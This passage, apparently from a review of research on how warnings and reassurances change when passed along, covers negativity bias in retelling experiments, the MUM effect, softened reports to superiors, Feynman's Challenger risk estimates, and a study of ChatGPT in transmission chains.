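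An icon array would prevent this kind of error only if people forwarded the picture itself. Every later reader would then see the original figures, much as the sixth person in the nuclear chains saw the original articles. Someone who describes the grids in their own words can still forget what the coloured figures stood for.

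## Stories with good and bad events

In the triclosan and nuclear chains, warnings and reassurances differed in number or vividness as well as in tone, so those experiments can't show whether people pass on bad news because it is bad. To test this, other researchers have written their own stories, in which they control the number of good and bad events or change a single detail and keep the rest of the text the same.

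Rozin and Royzman's *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* describes negativity bias as a tendency, partly innate and partly learned, of animals and people to give more weight to negative events, objects and traits than to positive ones. In one form, negative potency, a bad thing has a stronger effect than an equivalent good one. In another, negativity dominance, a mixture of good and bad seems worse than its parts would suggest. If this applies to risk messages, a text with one reassurance for every warning would worry readers, whereas the influence equation treats it as neutral.

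The good and bad events have to be equivalent to reveal a bias. A plane crash has larger consequences than a punctual landing, so people who talk only about the crash aren't necessarily biased.

A message can become more negative in at least four ways as people retell it. Retellers may remember bad events in general better than good ones. They may remember threats better, such as a poisonous plant, but not other bad events, such as a failed exam. They may remember good and bad events equally well but choose to pass on the bad ones. Or they may add their own criticism, which makes the message more negative even if good and bad facts survive equally. The remedy depends on the cause. Forwarding the original text would remove the effect of memory, but people could still choose the most alarming article to forward or add a comment.

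Stubbersfield (2022) points out in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* that most chain experiments can't separate what people remember from what they choose to pass on, because participants have to reproduce whatever they can recall.

### Events that could go either way

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) gave 92 chains of four people a story containing good, bad and ambiguous events. People were more likely to pass on the bad events than the good ones. They also interpreted the ambiguous events more and more negatively as the story moved along the chain.

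People who retell a story can make it more alarming by turning ambiguous events into bad ones, even if they forget nothing. Suppose a woman's doctor phones and asks her to come in. One person might write that she is worried about her test results, and the next that she is ill. A story with four good events, four bad and four ambiguous has a signal of 0.50. If a reteller turns three of the ambiguous events into bad ones and the fourth into a good one, the story has seven bad events and five good, and the signal rises to 0.58.

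When more of the bad events survived, people also tended to interpret more of the ambiguous events negatively. Bebbington and colleagues see this as a sign of a single, general bias. But the surviving bad events may have caused the negative interpretations, because they gave the next reader a gloomier context for ambiguous events such as the doctor's phone call.

The researchers had expected anxious people to pass on more bad news. They showed participants videos that either raised or lowered their anxiety, but this did not change how much bad news they passed on. Thomas Müller, in a discussion of the paper on Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), suggested that they should have included a group whose anxiety they left alone. Both videos might have shifted people in the same direction, though finding no difference between the two extremes is still informative. The stress test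 that Popovic and colleagues used made messages slightly milder, so neither experiment supports the idea that briefly frightening people makes their messages more alarming.

Piers Kelly raised a more serious objection in the same discussion. Fiction needs a problem, so readers who think the text is made up have a good reason to keep the trouble and drop the pleasant parts. Kelly wondered what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true.

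Stubbersfield's review describes a 1991 study in which Walker and Blaine planted good and bad rumours on an American college campus, and the bad ones spread more widely. Students presumably thought these rumours might be true, unlike fictional stories. But the spread of a rumour depends on what people choose to repeat as well as what they remember, so the study doesn't show which of these made the bad rumours spread more widely.

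### Retelling a story and sharing it

In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Alberto Acerbi tested the same stories in both ways. He preregistered the experiments, publishing his plans before collecting data, and ran each one twice.

In the first experiment, 1,080 people formed 360 chains of three. Each chain began with a story of five or six sentences. Acerbi had either left the story neutral or changed one detail to make it negative, threatening or disgusting. One story described a disease outbreak in a fictional hospital. In the disgusting version, people could catch the disease from contaminated faeces in the toilets, while in the neutral version they could catch it by touching one another. Each participant read the story and rewrote it as if for a friend. Coders then checked which of the nine to eleven original facts remained.

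In the second experiment, 1,200 people read the original stories and said whether they would share them, without having to remember or rewrite anything. Half imagined sharing anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and the other half imagined sharing with their friends on their favourite platform.

A positive coefficient in the table means that the version with the negative, threatening or disgusting detail did better than the neutral version.

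| Changed detail | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.126 (p < 0.001) | 0.644 (p < 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.010) |
| Threatening | 0.098 (p < 0.001) | 0.231 (p = 0.213) | 0.165 (p = 0.428) |
| Disgusting | 0.040 (p = 0.189) | −0.370 (p = 0.046) | −0.061 (p = 0.769) |

The retelling and sharing columns use different scales. Judging by the p-values, the retelling coefficients are differences in the proportion of facts that people kept, about 13 percentage points for the negative story and 10 for the threatening one. The sharing coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.644 means the odds of sharing were about 1.9 times as high for the negative version as for the neutral one. If 20 percent of people would share the neutral story, about 32 percent would share the negative one.

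The versions differed by 13 points, although Acerbi changed only one detail. Each story had at least nine facts, so one fact could raise the proportion by at most 11 points, and only if everyone kept it in one version and lost it in the other. The negative detail therefore probably helped people remember the rest of the story too, though the estimate isn't precise enough to be certain.

Negative content had an advantage both when people retold a story and when they only decided whether to share it, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Threatening content had a clear advantage only in retelling, which would make sense if people remember threats well but don't particularly want to pass them on. Acerbi suggests that online sharing may be less biased than word of mouth, because it doesn't require memory.

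The evidence on threats is weaker than it looks in the table. People were slightly more willing to share the threatening version in both settings. With the two results combined, the odds of sharing the threatening version could be anywhere from 7 percent lower to 60 percent higher than for the neutral version, so a modest preference for sharing threats remains possible.

Each kind of content also had only one story, so the results could look the same if the threatening story was duller than the negative one for some unrelated reason. Acerbi compared negative details with neutral ones but not positive ones, so people may have preferred emotional content of any kind. Both versions of the disgusting story described a hospital outbreak, which may have made both memorable and hidden any effect of the faeces.

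### Choosing what to send

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer gave people short product descriptions and let them choose which items to send on, so the results didn't depend on memory. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, lists hair dye, running shoes and acne medication among the products. According to Stubbersfield's review, people were more likely to send sentences about a threat than positive, neutral or other negative ones.

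The paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, adds that the preference persisted when the threats were very unlikely. It also appeared when people chose what to read. The researchers' department at Washington University in St. Louis found the result on likelihood surprising, explaining in *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* that one might expect people to share information according to how useful or relevant it is. If people in a chain show the same preference, a remote danger would be about as likely to be passed on as a probable one, and the listener would have trouble telling them apart once the speaker left out the numbers.

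Boyer also worked on six experiments that found nearly the opposite. In *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (2018), van Leeuwen, Boyer and two colleagues reported that people more often chose to send positive stories that were not very exciting. This preference seems to depend on the audience. According to Stubbersfield's review, participants preferred positive stories when writing to strangers and negative ones only when writing to friends.

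The type of material may also matter. A warning about hair dye is useful to anyone who dyes their hair, while an unpleasant anecdote may only upset a stranger. A warning can also make its sender look knowledgeable. In *Threat-related information suggests competence*, Boyer and Parren asked people which of two sources knew more, and people tended to choose the one that mentioned a danger over the one that didn't.

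Fay, Walker, Kashima and Perfors (2021) varied the social setting in an experiment with 425 people. According to Stubbersfield, negative content had an advantage when people had no audience or the receiver was absent, but not when the receiver was present, as in an ordinary conversation. The researchers think this is because people want to make a good impression on the person in front of them.

Their result doesn't explain the differences between the risk experiments. It predicts little or no tilt in the triclosan chains, where people talked face to face, and a stronger tilt in the flu chains, where people wrote to someone they never met. The experiments found the opposite. Social setting may still affect how people retell a story, but other differences between the experiments must have mattered more.

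### Adding an opinion

People can also make a message more negative by commenting on it when they retell it. In *The Dynamics of Distortion* (2021), Melumad, Meyer and Kim had people summarise news stories, then summarise other people's summaries. The ten experiments had 11,000 participants in total, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*. With each retelling, the summaries contained fewer facts and more opinions, and became more negative. The researchers call this "disagreeable personalization". They measured it with text-analysis software and human judges, because software can misread tone and judges can disagree.

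The proposed mechanism, as Grigorian and Ngoh (2022) explain in *Playing the Broken Phone Game*, is that people who think they know more than their audience want to guide it. They add their opinions and emphasise the negative because it attracts attention. They generally mean well. In one of the experiments, those who most wanted to persuade said they intended to highlight the story's positive aspects as well as its negative ones, so asking retellers about their intentions would not have revealed the slant.

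If this explanation is right, diffusion chains are close to a worst case for slant, because the researchers set them up so that every speaker knows more about the subject than the listener. Two colleagues who have both read a report might discuss it with much less slant.

The shift toward the negative appeared even when the original story contained nothing negative. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such a story can't become less negative, so almost any added negativity would count as a shift.

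Giving retellers access to the original story reduced the problem but did not prevent it. The articles seem to have had a similar effect in the nuclear chains. Melumad and colleagues advise companies in a crisis to repeat their message and monitor how people retell it.

They also found that people emphasised a product's good points when these were more unexpected than its bad ones. Some of what looks like negativity bias may therefore be a preference for surprise. Most people assume that soap is safe, so they are more surprised to hear that it might be dangerous than that a regulator approved it. *Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings* discusses earlier research by Breithaupt and colleagues, which found that retellings preserved a story's surprise while other information deteriorated.

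### When good behaviour survives better

Even in tests of memory, people don't always pass on bad events better than good ones. For *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) wrote ten very short stories, each in two versions with the same outcome. In one version somebody caused the outcome on purpose, and in the other it happened by accident. For example, Nigel finds that his bicycle has a flat tyre, either because somebody slashed it or because it ran over a thorn. Other stories involved deliberate kindness. Forty people formed ten chains of four and recalled the stories as accurately as they could.

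Moral stories in general survived no better than accidental ones. But more of a story survived when other readers had rated it as more morally good. The estimated effect was 0.80, four times its standard error. Ratings of moral badness did not help predict survival.

A second experiment also measured participants' arousal through the electrical activity of their skin. Morally good stories again did best, and people recalled the more arousing material less accurately. This is hard to reconcile with a common explanation of negativity bias, that bad news spreads because it excites people more.

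However, the first experiment doesn't establish a general preference for good news. Stories involving anger or disgust survived better than those involving happiness or gratitude, which looks more like negativity bias. The researchers also had only 20 texts, counting both versions of each story, and considered ten of their characteristics as possible predictors of survival. With so few texts, it is hard to tell whether moral goodness helped stories survive or the stories about kindness were easier to remember for another reason.

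Recent research on news also suggests that the bias depends on circumstances. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines over 150,000 headline experiments with five further experiments on 8,369 people. Across 398 news platforms, negative wording gave headlines no advantage on average, and its effect depended on what readers wanted from the news. However, headline tests measure what attracts readers, who could click on cheerful and gloomy stories equally often and still remember the gloomy ones better.

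In *Pausing to reflect during news consumption counteracts negativity biases in memory*, Sinclair, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied memory for news early in the COVID-19 pandemic. As the title indicates, people who stopped to think about what they were reading were less prone to negativity bias in what they remembered. Volunteers in a diffusion chain usually don't get this pause, because they must explain the message soon after hearing it.

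### When a false alarm is worth the cost

Negativity bias may persist because it is useful. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) consider a person who hears that a plant is poisonous. Someone who wrongly believes the claim misses a meal, but someone who wrongly doubts it may die. Claims about benefits have no such consistent imbalance. A hunter who wrongly doubts a report of good hunting loses an opportunity, and one who wrongly believes it wastes a day. Fessler and colleagues conclude that natural selection should have made people more willing to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits. They compare this bias to a smoke detector, which manufacturers make sensitive enough to react to burnt toast because missing a fire would be much worse.

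To test the prediction, the researchers wrote ten facts in two ways. One wording gave the percentage of people who were harmed by an activity, and the other gave the percentage who benefited without harm. When 202 volunteers rated how believable the facts were on a scale from 1 to 7, the hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In a second study, the difference was greatest among people who saw the world as dangerous. The researchers also found more hazards than benefits in collections of urban legends and supernatural beliefs.

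The ratings show that people believe warnings slightly more readily, but not why. A lifetime of advertising could also teach people to distrust good news. Kelly's point about fiction applies to the urban legends too, since a legend in which nothing goes wrong makes a poor story.

The argument about costs holds whether or not evolution produced the bias. Suppose a hiker hears that a spring may be contaminated. Boiling the water takes an hour, and drinking contaminated water costs 50 hours of illness. If $p$ is the probability of contamination, boiling is worthwhile when

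$$50p > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.02.$$

If a hiker drinks from 100 springs, each with a 10 percent chance of contamination, boiling the water every time takes 100 hours. Never boiling it leads to about ten illnesses and about 500 lost hours. About 90 of the 100 warnings are false alarms, but the hiker is right to act on all of them and to tell other hikers about the risk.

### Why each person should not add a little more

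The hiker's rule already takes the harm of illness into account by setting the threshold at 2 percent instead of 50. If the person who passes on the warning also exaggerates the probability "to be on the safe side", the next hiker counts that harm twice. In a chain, this happens at every retelling.

Suppose each person who passes on the warning doubles the stated odds of contamination (the probability that the water is bad divided by the probability that it is fine). The table shows the risk people hear about for two springs.

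| Retellings | Actual risk 1% | Actual risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 7% | 47% |
| 5 | 24% | 78% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

At the first spring, boiling the water takes an hour and prevents only half an hour of illness on average, so hikers are better off drinking it untreated. After two retellings, the reported risk is about 4 percent, and hikers start boiling the water. After ten, both springs seem almost certain to make people ill, and a ranger with a single testing kit would no longer know which to test first, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other.

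Speakers who exaggerate a risk also take the decision away from the listener. A hiker who is short of fuel might need ten hours to gather wood and boil the water. Boiling is worthwhile for this hiker only if the risk is above 20 percent, so a 10 percent risk is worth taking. After two retellings the reported risk is 31 percent, and the hiker spends ten hours to avoid an average loss of five hours. An accurate probability would have let both hikers make the right choice.

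People who pass on warnings in real life rarely state a probability, but they can also exaggerate a risk by leaving out a reassurance. Someone who forgets to mention that a ranger tested the spring last week makes the water seem more dangerous without saying anything false. To correct for the exaggeration, a listener would need to know how many people had retold the warning and how much each had added to the apparent risk.

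Speakers have a good reason to make a warning prominent. At the rate of loss in the later part of the triclosan chains, a fact has about a one in three chance of surviving five retellings. Saying the warning first, or saying it twice, should help it survive without changing the stated size of the risk.

Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, found a similar build-up in an experiment with a simple decision task. People with a motive to favour one answer made more biased decisions when they were in a social network. Changing which of the others' judgments they saw reduced the effect, even though the people themselves were no less biased.

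## When warnings are held back

Warnings outlasted reassurances in the triclosan chains, but people can also talk one another out of a warning. The framework that Kasperson and colleagues proposed allows for both amplification and attenuation. Attenuation appears in settings as different as an online game about a disaster, a waiting room where somebody has to deliver bad news, and NASA before it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

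### Seventy-five seconds to leave

In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) gave 2,480 online workers $2 each in a game where a disaster could wipe out the money at any moment. Players could stay put or spend $1 to escape. They played in groups of 10 to 60, and each player had four neighbours in the group. The game stopped without notice after 75 seconds, and in half the groups the disaster struck at that point.

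One player in each group, the informant, learned at the start whether the disaster was coming. The others knew only that it might come and that somebody had accurate information. The informant's neighbours could see who the informant was. Anyone could press a "Safe" or a "Danger" button, which turned their marker blue or red on their neighbours' screens for five seconds. Players who left could not send any more signals, and their neighbours did not know they had left.

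| | Disaster strikes | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | $1, plus 10 cents for each other player who left | $1, plus 10 cents for each other player who stayed |
| Stay | nothing | $2, plus 10 cents for each other player who stayed |

The researchers included the ten-cent bonuses to encourage players to tell each other the truth. The bonuses gave players who left a reason to do so, since they earned more whenever others chose correctly, but they didn't work for players who intended to stay. Those players lost everything if the disaster came, so the others' choices affected their earnings only when there was no disaster, and then they earned more if the others stayed. A player who meant to stay and cared only about money therefore had a reason to press "Safe" and none to press "Danger". This may partly explain the results, and it fits the finding that selfish and risk-seeking players were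 more likely to send safe signals.

Another 168 people played with the same payoffs but could not communicate. Of the 152 who had no inside information, 65 (43 percent) left. When no disaster was coming, connected players were less likely to leave than these isolated players. When a disaster was coming, connected players were generally also less likely to leave in time, even though every group included someone who knew the truth. Only groups of 10 or 20 in which a player's neighbours tended to be each other's neighbours did about as well as the isolated players, and no type of group did better.

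Connected players in groups of 20 made the right choice slightly more often overall than isolated players, 55 to 63 percent of the time compared with 52 percent, but their mistakes cost them more. When a disaster struck, they earned an average of $0.47, while a group that communicated perfectly would have earned $2.90 each. Shirado and colleagues attribute the $2.43 difference to miscommunication. That figure measures what better communication could have gained, but it overstates the harm that communication did. If 43 percent of a group of 20 had left without talking to anyone, the group would have averaged only about $0.80 each, so by that comparison being connected cost each player about a third of a dollar.

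### Where the reassurance came from

When a disaster was coming, about 40 percent of the players in a typical group of 20 were signalling "Safe" within ten seconds, compared with about 60 percent when none was coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and whether a signal was true made no detectable difference to its spread.

A danger signal affected a neighbour's behaviour more than a safe signal did, as negativity bias would predict. Reassurance spread anyway because more people started it. Players who had received no signals were more likely to press "Safe" than "Danger". Each safe signal then cut the rate at which a neighbour sent warnings by about 39%, and the rate at which they left by 40%. If these effects multiply, as the researchers' statistical model assumes, someone with three reassuring neighbours would leave at about a fifth of the usual rate.

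This process differs from the one in the triclosan chains, where the articles gave the first speaker plenty of warnings to pass on. Most players in the game had no information, so they made some up. When about 160 people played it in classrooms and then discussed it, some said they had taken silence to mean that all was well and told their neighbours so. Others described a problem with repeating a warning. Signals faded after five seconds, so a player had to press the button again to keep warning people. Some neighbours of the informant took this as a sign of doubt and didn't pass the warning on.

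Worried players may also have left early, so that only the calm ones remained to send signals. The researchers tested this in 64 more groups, where players could either keep signalling after they left or see which neighbours had left. These changes helped in some groups, but overall, connected players were still less likely to leave than isolated ones.

### What four rounds taught the players

Shirado (2022), in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, tested whether groups learn from facing danger repeatedly. The experiment had 2,786 participants in 180 groups of about 15. In the 120 main groups, people played four rounds for half the original stakes, and found out after each round whether the disaster had struck. The informant stayed the same throughout, but nobody else knew who it was. Some players were isolated, some had fixed connections, and some could change whose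 signals they saw after learning how other players had performed.

| | Left in time, round 1 | Increase over the four rounds | Rightly stayed, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 23% | 22 points | 77% |
| Fixed connections | 21% | 33 points | 92% |
| Changeable connections | 19% | 47 points | 89% |

In the first round, connected players left in time about as often as isolated ones, and chance could easily explain the small differences. Shirado writes in the paper's discussion that communication reduced necessary evacuations, but these figures show only that it did not increase them. Only 23 percent of isolated players left, compared with 43 percent in 2020, so the rate had little room to fall.

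Shirado also traced how far signals travelled. A cascade began when a player sent a signal that none of their neighbours had sent, and it grew as others followed. Safe signals set off more cascades than danger signals in every round, whether or not a disaster was coming. When one was coming, false reassurance produced larger cascades than true warnings in the first round, but smaller ones after that.

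The statistical tests show the same change. In the first round, true and false signals did not differ detectably in how far they spread (p = 0.97 with fixed connections and 0.84 with changeable ones). By the fourth round, they did (p < 0.001 for both). These tests combine groups with and without a disaster, so false reassurance could spread further than true warnings in some groups even if true and false signals spread about equally far overall.

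Shirado's method may slightly exaggerate the growth of warnings. It counts players who left after a neighbour's warning as part of the danger cascade, so a cascade could grow because people acted on a warning without passing it on. But the share of players signalling "Danger" also rose sharply in the fourth round, so people must have relayed more warnings too.

Connected players who had been through a disaster in round 1 were more likely to leave in round 2, even when no second disaster was coming. Isolated players showed no such effect. Players who could change their connections also learned whom to trust. When they could connect to someone who had just chosen correctly, they did so 78 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for someone who had just chosen wrongly. The informants gradually gained followers.

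Neither kind of learning was enough by itself. Groups improved less when Shirado picked a new informant each round, because players could no longer use a good record to identify the person who knew the truth. Shirado also placed 567 newcomers in copies of the networks that experienced players had built, with the informant in the same central position. When a disaster was coming, the newcomers did no better than other beginners.

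### The mum effect

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back bad news that has nothing to do with them. They called this tendency the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, volunteers who thought they were comparing deodorants overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately because there was very good news, or very bad news, for him. A man playing Lester then walked in.

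Almost everyone, 35 of the 36 volunteers, told him about the message, according to Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984), in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*. Of those who had heard that the news was good, 82 percent told him so. Only 26 percent of the others told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. (The percentages fit 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19, a difference that would arise by chance only once or twice in a thousand experiments.)

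The volunteers passed on the fact and left out the tone, whereas in the triclosan chains most of the facts disappeared and the tone became more negative. But Lester's news wasn't a warning, because whatever had happened at home had already happened, and he would learn about it as soon as he called. People might be more willing to speak about a possible danger, since keeping quiet takes away the listener's chance to avoid it.

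A follow-up in 1972 by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee showed that people's willingness to pass on bad news depends on who is listening. A volunteer in a waiting room took a message for one of two people who had stepped out. When the person it concerned came back first, every volunteer passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person came back first, 85 percent said what kind of news it was. People evidently don't mind discussing bad news with someone it doesn't affect. For a volunteer, describing tumours in mice to a stranger may be more like this than like telling someone that they are ill.

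The effect also occurs without a face-to-face meeting. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. People who found the postcards forwarded more of the ones with good news than the ones with bad news, but only when the news was important. This happened in every city except Madrid. If warnings follow the same pattern, people are most likely to hold back the most serious ones.

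Researchers disagree about why people keep quiet. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend wanted to know it. Their reluctance to tell the friend averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Among the 309 students in the analysis, fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12).

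Some of that gap comes from the study's design. Dibble analysed the good and bad results together, and students delivering a pass had no reason to fear upsetting a friend, so this fear was bound to correlate with reluctance. The student was also not to blame for the friend's failure. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Bond and Anderson, described by The Decision Lab, people giving out test results were slower to deliver bad ones only if they believed they were visible to the test-taker, which suggests that they were worried about how they came across.

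That worry is reasonable. BPS, the British Psychological Society's website, describes experiments in which people imagined receiving biopsy results. They rated a nurse who told them they had cancer as less likeable than one who brought good news, but the bad news did not lower their rating of a second nurse who was only there to book an appointment.

A clear duty to pass on the news can overcome the reluctance. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who were instructed to tell their subordinates about budget decisions. The students preferred to deliver refusals in person, although the researchers had expected them to send memos to avoid an awkward conversation. The students had no choice about whether to deliver the news, though, and they were delivering it to subordinates.

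### Telling the boss

Company employees often have to report bad news to someone who controls their pay and promotion. In an article reposted by Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014), researchers describe reviewing the records of 56 experienced software project managers. The managers' reports were biased 60 percent of the time, and the bias made the project look better than it was more than twice as often as it made it look worse.

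If a warning has to pass through three levels, and there is a 40 percent chance that someone softens it at each one, it reaches the top unsoftened about one time in five ($0.6^3 \approx 0.22$). This is only an illustration, because the study measured one level of reporting, and a manager who knows that subordinates are optimistic might correct for the softening.

People seem to hold back warnings largely because they lack power. Carrier Management (2014), summarising 14 studies of information technology projects, attributes the positive spin mainly to employees' weaker position. In a survey of about 900 junior doctors, described in AMA's *To err is human. To speak up?*, the doctors said they would be much more likely to point out a mistake if an intern had made it. William Martinez, one of the researchers, attributes this to the difference in power and to how people expect the other person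 to react.

People may distort less of what they tell a supportive boss. In 1986, Fulk and Mani surveyed more than 300 employees at eight levels of a public utility, according to The Decision Lab. Employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive reported distorting less of the information they passed upward, while those who were unsure what their job required reported distorting more. Employees described both their bosses and their own behaviour, so the survey can't show whether supportive bosses made people more honest or whether people with less to hide got on better with their bosses.

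Employees may hold information back more because they feel they have little control over the outcome than because they fear the boss. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied about 10,000 assessments of employees' ideas at a large consumer goods company. In some cases, middle managers passed fewer ideas up when the hierarchy around them was steeper, although economic theory predicts that a manager with more superiors should pass more up, because someone else will catch any bad ones. In a laboratory experiment, people passed far fewer ideas up when they believed they had little control over the outcome, while fear of criticism made little difference.

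Employees may feel more obliged to report a danger than to suggest an idea for a new shampoo. But if the same explanation applies to warnings, a company that promises not to punish bad news will still miss some of it when employees think nobody will act on what they report.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman noted that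 at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The engineers' figure was closer to the historical record. Of almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early failures of new designs were left out, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

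Feynman also reports separate estimates for the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers whose estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower. Feynman gives each group's own estimate but does not follow a number up the hierarchy, so his figures don't show how the disagreement arose. The Decision Lab considers it likely that each level of the hierarchy made the risk sound smaller. If three levels had done this equally, each would have divided the risk by about seven.

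Some evidence suggests that the managers' figure didn't start with the engineers. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An estimate based on this argument would have come from management, without any engineer needing to soften anything. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

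The report has better evidence that warnings weakened because what counted as a problem changed. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a seal failed only after a cut three times as deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor.

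The engine's turbine blades had a similar history. Under the rules for civil aircraft, a cracked blade counted as a failure. NASA came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and because cracks seemed to grow slowly, it treated them as a maintenance problem instead of a danger to the flight. The warning would have weakened even if everyone had passed on every fact about the cracks. A coder scoring the message signal might have labelled "we found cracks in the blades" as negative at first and neutral later.

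### What differs from the hazard chains

The table compares these cases with the hazard chains on four conditions that could affect whether people pass on a warning.

| | Does the sender pay for a false alarm? | Does the receiver have power over the sender? | Does the truth come out? | Is it about the sender's own work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triclosan and nuclear chains | no | no | no | no | signal rose |
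| Danger game, first round | slightly | no | only after the game | no | reassurance spread further |
| Danger game, later rounds | slightly | at most by dropping a connection | after every round | no | true warnings spread further |
| Glenn Lester's message | no | no | when he calls home | no | people left out the bad part |
| Software project reports | probably | yes | usually, by the deadline | yes | mostly too optimistic |
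| Shuttle estimates | yes | yes | rarely | yes | managers saw far less risk |

Attenuation can happen when nobody has power over the sender, as it did in the first round of the game and in the Lester experiment. The junior doctors' answers suggest that such power makes attenuation worse. Researchers could test this in a chain by telling half the speakers that their listener will set their pay.

A plausible reason the game and the triclosan chains came out differently is that false alarms lost people money only in the game. The triclosan volunteers earned the same whatever they said, and their listeners did not have to give up their toothpaste. In the game, a false alarm that made one person leave cost that person a dollar and the sender ten cents. At NASA, a false alarm could delay a launch, and Feynman describes how pressure to keep to the schedule weakened the safety criteria. However,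 Shirado and colleagues also made leaving cheaper, and connected players still tended to stay, so the amount lost may matter less than having to give something up at all.

Finding out the truth reversed the pattern in the game, but disasters struck in half of all rounds. People learn much more slowly when disasters are rare. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. If the true risk was 1 in 100, a run of 24 successes had a 79 percent chance, so it was almost no evidence for the managers' figure. Officials still treated past success as a reason to accept the same faults again. Feynman compared this argument to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

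The effect of reporting on one's own work is the hardest to isolate, because people usually do so to someone with power over them. The engine estimates are weak evidence of it. The independent consultant gave the highest risk, and the engineers at the company that built the engines gave one about 30 times lower than the Marshall engineers did. The shuttle estimates therefore differed among engineers as well as between engineers and managers.

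## Language models in a chain

People retell a warning from memory, and they leave out some facts because they have forgotten them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has the whole message available while it writes the next one. Researchers can therefore rule out forgetting when a fact goes missing from a short message in a chain of models. The method is otherwise much the same as with people. A researcher gives a model a text and an instruction, such as to summarise it, then gives the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction but without the original text.

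### An early ChatGPT model kept the bad news

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT the texts from five earlier experiments on people. They told it to shorten each text and said it could omit information. They ran five chains of three steps for each experiment.

One text was a story about a girl who flies to Australia, which Bebbington and colleagues had given to people. She sits near a man with a nasty cold (bad), moves to business class (good) and sees a man take an old woman's bag (ambiguous). The model's summaries kept a larger share of the bad events than of the good ones, by 12 percentage points on average. They also turned most of the ambiguous events into bad ones, as a summary would if it called the man with the bag a thief.

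Threats had a much bigger advantage in another text, which described products such as running shoes. A statement that the strap could cause sprained ankles counted as a threat, one that the fabric might smell was merely negative, and one that the maker analyses how customers run was neutral. Threats survived 52 points better than the other statements, while merely negative statements survived only 7 points better than neutral ones. But the text mentioned a friend who wanted to buy the product, so much of the 52-point gap may reflect a sensible choice to warn a buyer about injuries before smells. The text about the flight to Australia is a fairer test of bias because it leaves nobody with a decision to make.

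Five chains are not much evidence, particularly because Acerbi and Stubbersfield had found in advance that the model's output varied little. The low p-values suggest that the model would treat the same story the same way again, but we can infer little from them about other stories. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single summary would have given nearly the same result.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the pattern to the model's training text, which contains the biases of the people who wrote it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, takes this as a sign that the biases exist outside the laboratory too. Acerbi and Stubbersfield warned that their results might not apply to later models. The later chain studies below measured other things, so they don't show whether newer models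 still retain bad events better than good ones.

### Where repeated rewriting leads

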